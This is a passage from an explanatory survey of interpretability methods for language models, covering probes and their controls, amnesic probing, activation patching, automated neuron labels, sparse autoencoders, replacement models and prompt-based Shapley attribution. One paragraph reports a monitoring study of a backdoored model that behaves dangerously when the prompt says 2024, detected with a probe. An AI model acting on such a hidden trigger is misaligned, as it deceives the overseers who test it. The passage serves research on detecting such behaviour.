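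*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that probes do need a baseline, but not this one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, while the random task gives it the same label every time, so the best model for the random task only memorises each word's label. Later researchers have designed controls for their own tasks. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will help. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the real probes beat this control by an average of about 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B.

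### What a probe's weights show

A probe's weights have the same suppressor problem as other regression weights, so a large weight does not show that an activation contains the signal. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a direction (a weighted combination of activations) "dead weight" if the probe gives it a large weight but swapping its value between two inputs hardly changes the network's output.

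*The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, builds probes by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones, without fitting weights. These probes were about as accurate as logistic regression, and their directions had more influence on the models' outputs. For a yes/no label, the difference between the averages is proportional to each activation's covariance with the label, so it is close to the activation patterns that Haufe and colleagues had recommended for brain recordings ten years earlier.

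To find out whether a model uses what a probe detects, researchers have to change the activations. In amnesic probing, they remove the probe's direction:

new a = a − (w·a / ‖w‖²) × w

and measure how the model's behaviour changes. Suppose the loan-score model had a second hidden unit, k, that always equals S but has a weight of 0 in the score. A probe for savings would read k and be right every time. Removing its direction sets k to 0, and no score changes. But it would be wrong to conclude that savings don't matter, because h also depends on them.

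The usual procedure is therefore to fit another probe to what is left and remove that too. Here the second probe would be S ≈ ⅓ + ⅔h. Removing it sets h to 0, and the bank then refuses everyone. However, h also carries information about the payment record, so we can't attribute the refusals to savings alone. Barez and colleagues warn that a duplicate can hide the effect of a removal, and that a removal can damage other information.

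Another test, activation patching, copies activations from one input to another. Copying k from an applicant who has savings to one who has none changes nothing. Copying h from an approved applicant to our refused applicant raises the score from 2 to 6. In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations. Barez and colleagues report that steering along one direction strongly affects whether a model refuses requests, but they caution that a successful intervention may work by changing several things at once.

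For some purposes, such as monitoring, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information. In one experiment, researchers studied a model that behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and dangerously when it gave 2024. They ran the model on short exchanges in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked if it is doing something dangerous, and took the difference between the average activations for the two answers as a direction. In over 99 per cent of comparisons, a prompt that triggered the dangerous behaviour scored higher on this direction than one that did not. A monitor built this way could be useful even if the direction plays no part in producing the behaviour, since the two kinds of prompt may produce such different activations that many directions would separate them.

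### Text that activates a neuron

Researchers usually apply maximum activation analysis to a language model by searching a collection of texts for passages that strongly activate a neuron. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that what a neuron appears to respond to can depend on the collection. For neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, the most strongly activating sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron seemed to respond to historical events or to dates at the start of a sentence, such as "On 15 September 1940". In novels, the sentences that activated it most described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

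The researchers then examined 25 randomly chosen neurons with four datasets. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top examples or a random selection:

| Sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 20 of 25 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 27 of 33 |
| Ten random sentences | 4 of 29 |

Across the four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. Random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of activations, also have top examples that share a clear theme, so such examples are weak evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

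Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens partly because similar sentences have similar activations. The few most extreme sentences in any direction are likely to be close together and so to have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the extreme sentences differ between datasets. Some patterns held more widely. In each dataset, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily as the neuron's activation increased for about a quarter of the word-neuron pairs tested. But only 7.4 per cent of pairs showed this in both the novels and the Wikipedia questions.

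The hidden unit in the loan-score model could produce a similar illusion, because it responds to the combination of savings and a clean payment record. At a bank where every applicant has a clean record, the top examples differ from the others only in having savings, so an analyst might label the unit "savings". An analyst at a bank where every applicant has savings might label it "clean record" instead. Neither analyst could identify the combination from their own bank's data.

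### Automated descriptions

Nobody can read the top examples for hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead. GPT-4 first wrote a short description of a neuron based on passages and the neuron's activations on them. Using only the description, it then predicted the neuron's activation for each token in a set of passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations over all the tokens.

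OpenAI published GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of the descriptions, about a third of 1 per cent, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than those written by people. Some neurons may have no short description.

A description that misses half of what a neuron does can get a middling score. If we describe h as "responds to savings" and predict its activation as S, the correlation over the eight loan applicants is 0.58. The full description, "responds to savings with a clean record", scores 1. At the bank where savings and a clean record always occur together, both descriptions score 1, so the score depends on the dataset, as the top examples do.

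*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 descriptions in two stricter ways. The observational test checks whether a neuron activates on every text that fits the description and on no others. The intervention test checks whether changing the neuron affects how the model handles the concept. Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates, and the intervention test found little or no evidence that the neurons had the effects their descriptions implied. OpenAI had acknowledged that its method ignored such effects. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help to count sentences.

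### Sparse autoencoders

Superposition, in which each neuron helps to represent several learned features, is one proposed reason why neurons are hard to describe. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to separate these features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives the standard form:

z = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Here x is the list of activations from one layer, z is a longer list of learned features and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from them. The function σ sets low values to zero. Training minimises

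‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (a penalty for having many non-zero features)

The penalty works like the lasso's, but it limits how many features are active for each token. The full list of features can contain tens of thousands.

For example, suppose a layer has only two neurons but represents three topics, French, law and football, as directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Both neurons respond to more than one topic. An autoencoder can multiply the activations by each direction, add up the results and set negative totals to zero. A French text has the activations (1, 0), which give totals of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and so features of 1, 0 and 0, which identify the topic exactly. A French text about law has the activations (0.5, 0.87), which give features of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both topics are identified but at half strength. This simple method works well only when few features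 are active at once, which is why sparsity matters.

The autoencoder finds directions but does not name them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended the GPT-4 approach from neurons to these learned features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a recent version of the procedure:

1. For each feature, collect up to ten of the passages that activate it most, plus five from each quarter of its range of non-zero activations.
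2. Have a language model write a one-sentence description.
3. Give a different language model the description and some new passages, and ask it whether the feature is active in each one.
4. Include harder cases, in which the feature is inactive but a similar one is active.

Sampling from the whole range helps with a weakness of the earlier work on images, where people could predict extreme activations much better than slightly weaker ones.

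### Recent tests of the labels

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) often labelled a learned feature by the word it makes a model more likely to produce. To test how general some of these labels were, they wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A feature that simply meant "say 'during'" should have been active for all twelve, but no feature was. Each one seemed to cover only some of the contexts in which the word occurs, so a short label made it sound more general than it was.

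*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a common scoring test in which a language model is given a label and a passage with some tokens marked, and has to decide whether the marked tokens fit the label. On stored tests of 500 GPT-2 features, the language models had a balanced accuracy of 0.838 (the average of their accuracy on passages where the feature is active and on passages where it is not, so guessing scores 0.5). A rule that ignored the label and only counted the marks scored 0.969. The software had put an average of 3.6 marks on passages where the feature was inactive and 1.9 where it was active.

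The counting rule had an unfair advantage, because Chen gave it the number of marks in the inactive passages. A rule without that information still scored 0.902 on another 500 features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a label is right. The labels did contain information, though much less than the earlier scores suggest. When Chen removed the clues by cutting passages at random points, one scoring model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations using the right labels, and 0.013 using shuffled labels.

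Chen also cites two 2026 studies that resemble the scrambling tests for saliency maps. Autoencoders trained on language models with random weights, or built with random feature directions, scored close to properly trained autoencoders. As with Bolukbasi's random directions, a plausible description of a feature does not show that the model uses it.

Chanin tested whether the usual quality measures distinguish better autoencoders from worse ones. The label score was repeatable, averaging 0.839 over five runs on the same autoencoder with a standard deviation of 0.004, so a difference of more than about 0.016 between single runs is unlikely to be chance. But when Chanin compared four similar designs, each trained three times, only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between the designs that clearly exceeded random variation, and the label score was not one of them. Chanin also tested several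 other measures on artificial data with known features. The label score needs real text and could not be tested this way, so it remains unclear how well it tracks an autoencoder's quality.

### Replacement models

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model but not how one layer's features produce the next layer's. To study that, Ameisen and colleagues build a replacement model, which substitutes learned features for the original MLPs and leaves attention unchanged.

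They train the new parts on the original model's internal activations. Each learned feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (a penalty for having many active features)

where y is what the original MLP produces at a layer, ŷ is the sum of the features' contributions there, and the first sum runs over all layers. The researchers did this for a small 18-layer model, with up to 10 million features, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million.

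The simplest measure of fidelity is how often the two models have the same most likely next token. The largest version of the 18-layer replacement agreed with the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test used only prompts whose next token the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the result. TREPAN's trees had higher fidelity, from 86 to 96 per cent, but they chose between a few classes rather than thousands of tokens. Errors also build up in the replacement, because each layer works with the slightly wrong output of earlier layers.

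To explain a single prompt, the researchers therefore adjust the replacement model by keeping the attention patterns fixed and adding a correction at each layer and token for whatever the learned features miss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that these corrections make the replacement reproduce the original model exactly on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the learned features are right.

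The linear surrogate for the loan-score model, −1 + 2J + 2S + 2P, shows the difficulty. It gives our refused applicant 3 points instead of 2, and adding a correction of −1 makes it match the model's score. But if the applicant had a clean payment record, the corrected formula would give 4 points and the model would give 6. If the applicant had no savings, the formula would give 0 and the model would still give 2.

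Ameisen and colleagues draw the result as a graph that links the prompt's tokens to the learned features, and the features to the output. Two scores measure how much of the computation the graph leaves to corrections. The completeness score is the share of the important parts' inputs that comes from features or tokens. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that can be traced back to the prompt. On one example prompt, the graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. When each feature could contribute only to its own layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

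The more demanding test is to change something in both models and compare the effects. The researchers switched off individual features and measured how others responded. The strength of a link in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. One layer after a change, the two models' responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Researchers therefore have to treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them on the original model.

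*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a graph in which a feature for Texas becomes active before the model answers "Austin". It argues that the graph directly explains the replacement model, and explains the original model only if the replacement is faithful to it. If faithful means having the same outputs, the replacement could be faithful and still use a different mechanism. Interventions on the original model reduce this worry but don't remove it, because researchers can test only some of the graph's links.

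Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can also miss steps that depend on attention. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph linked the answer to a feature for text that follows the letter B, but it could not show how the model had picked out 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention. In the graph for a disguised request to write malware, nearly everything at the disguised words was a correction.

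Replacement models do not fit the usual classification. A replacement model is a surrogate, which most schemes treat as model-agnostic, but it is also model-specific, because building it requires the activations of every layer and it keeps some of the original model's parts. It most resembles the decompositional methods of the 1990s, which extracted rules from a network one unit at a time. Replacement models are also hard to classify by scope, since researchers train one on many texts and then correct it for a single prompt.

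### Changing the prompt

Sensitivity analysis needs the least adaptation. Someone who can only send prompts to a model can delete or reword part of a prompt, such as a word, a sentence, or a pasted document, and compare the answers.

Deleting a sentence from a prompt tests something different from rewording it. Suppose a bank asks a language model to assess an applicant and the prompt includes the sentence "She has missed several payments." Deleting that sentence leaves the model with no information about her payment record, which tests how much the assessment depends on mentioning the subject at all. Changing it to "She has never missed a payment" shows how a clean record would change the assessment, as an individual curve does. Deleting single words can make the text ungrammatical or reverse its meaning, as when "not" is removed, so deleting whole sentences is often safer.

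Repetition can mislead anyone who deletes one part at a time. If two sentences both mention the missed payments, and either alone would cause a refusal, deletion gives both a value of zero. Shapley values, which average over all orders of adding the parts, split the credit equally. They need only the model's outputs, but they need many of them. For a prompt with M parts, the numbers of queries are:

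| Method | Queries | 10 parts | 20 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete each part once | M + 1 | 11 | 21 |
| Delete each part and each pair | 1 + M + M(M − 1)/2 | 56 | 211 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^M | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Shapley values from 738 random orders | 738(M − 1) + 2 | 6,644 | 14,024 |

The last row comes from a standard bound on sampling error. If the output is a probability, so that adding a part can change it by at most 1 in either direction, then

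number of orders ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / ε²

guarantees that the estimate for any one part is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, this gives 738. Fewer orders are often enough in practice, because most parts change the output much less than the bound allows. With ten parts, it takes fewer queries to compute the exact values than to meet this guarantee by sampling. With twenty, sampling needs about a 75th as many.

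These figures assume that the service reports the probability of an answer. If it returns only text, and the same prompt can produce different answers, the analyst has to repeat each query and count how often each answer appears. A hundred repetitions estimate a probability with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. Deleting each of 20 parts once would then take 2,100 queries, and exact Shapley values for ten parts would take 102,400. An analyst who can't run that many queries can divide a long prompt into a few large parts, test those, and subdivide only the ones that matter. This can miss large parts that matter only in combination.

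Researchers can also use queries to find differences between models. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers in 2026 gave two models the same prompts and had a third language model summarise how their answers differed. The method matched a comparison based on sparse autoencoders in many respects and found more general differences in behaviour. Like any method based on outputs, it can suggest what has changed but not which internal parts are responsible.

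### Closed and open weights

The available methods therefore depend on access to the model. If a developer lets outsiders send prompts but does not release the weights, an outside auditor can reword prompts, estimate Shapley values or fit a surrogate to the answers, but cannot train a probe or look up a neuron's activations. Anthropic could build a replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku because it had the weights, and outsiders without them cannot repeat the work. Anyone with enough computing power can apply both kinds of method to an open-weight model.

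Open-weight models trail closed models by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a common index on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, the gap was 177 days. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

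The internal methods are further behind than these figures suggest, because researchers have mostly tested them on much smaller models. The 2026 studies of probes and feature labels used GPT-2 and models with two to eight billion parameters. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), a public library for building graphs like Anthropic's, was tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters, while Ergo has about 1.1 trillion.

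Researchers can study an open-weight model as a kind of surrogate for a closed one, hoping the two work similarly. People outside the company that owns the closed model can measure the surrogate's fidelity only by comparing the two models' answers. Two models could answer the same prompts alike and still use different internal features, so a probe or feature label that works on one may not work on the other.
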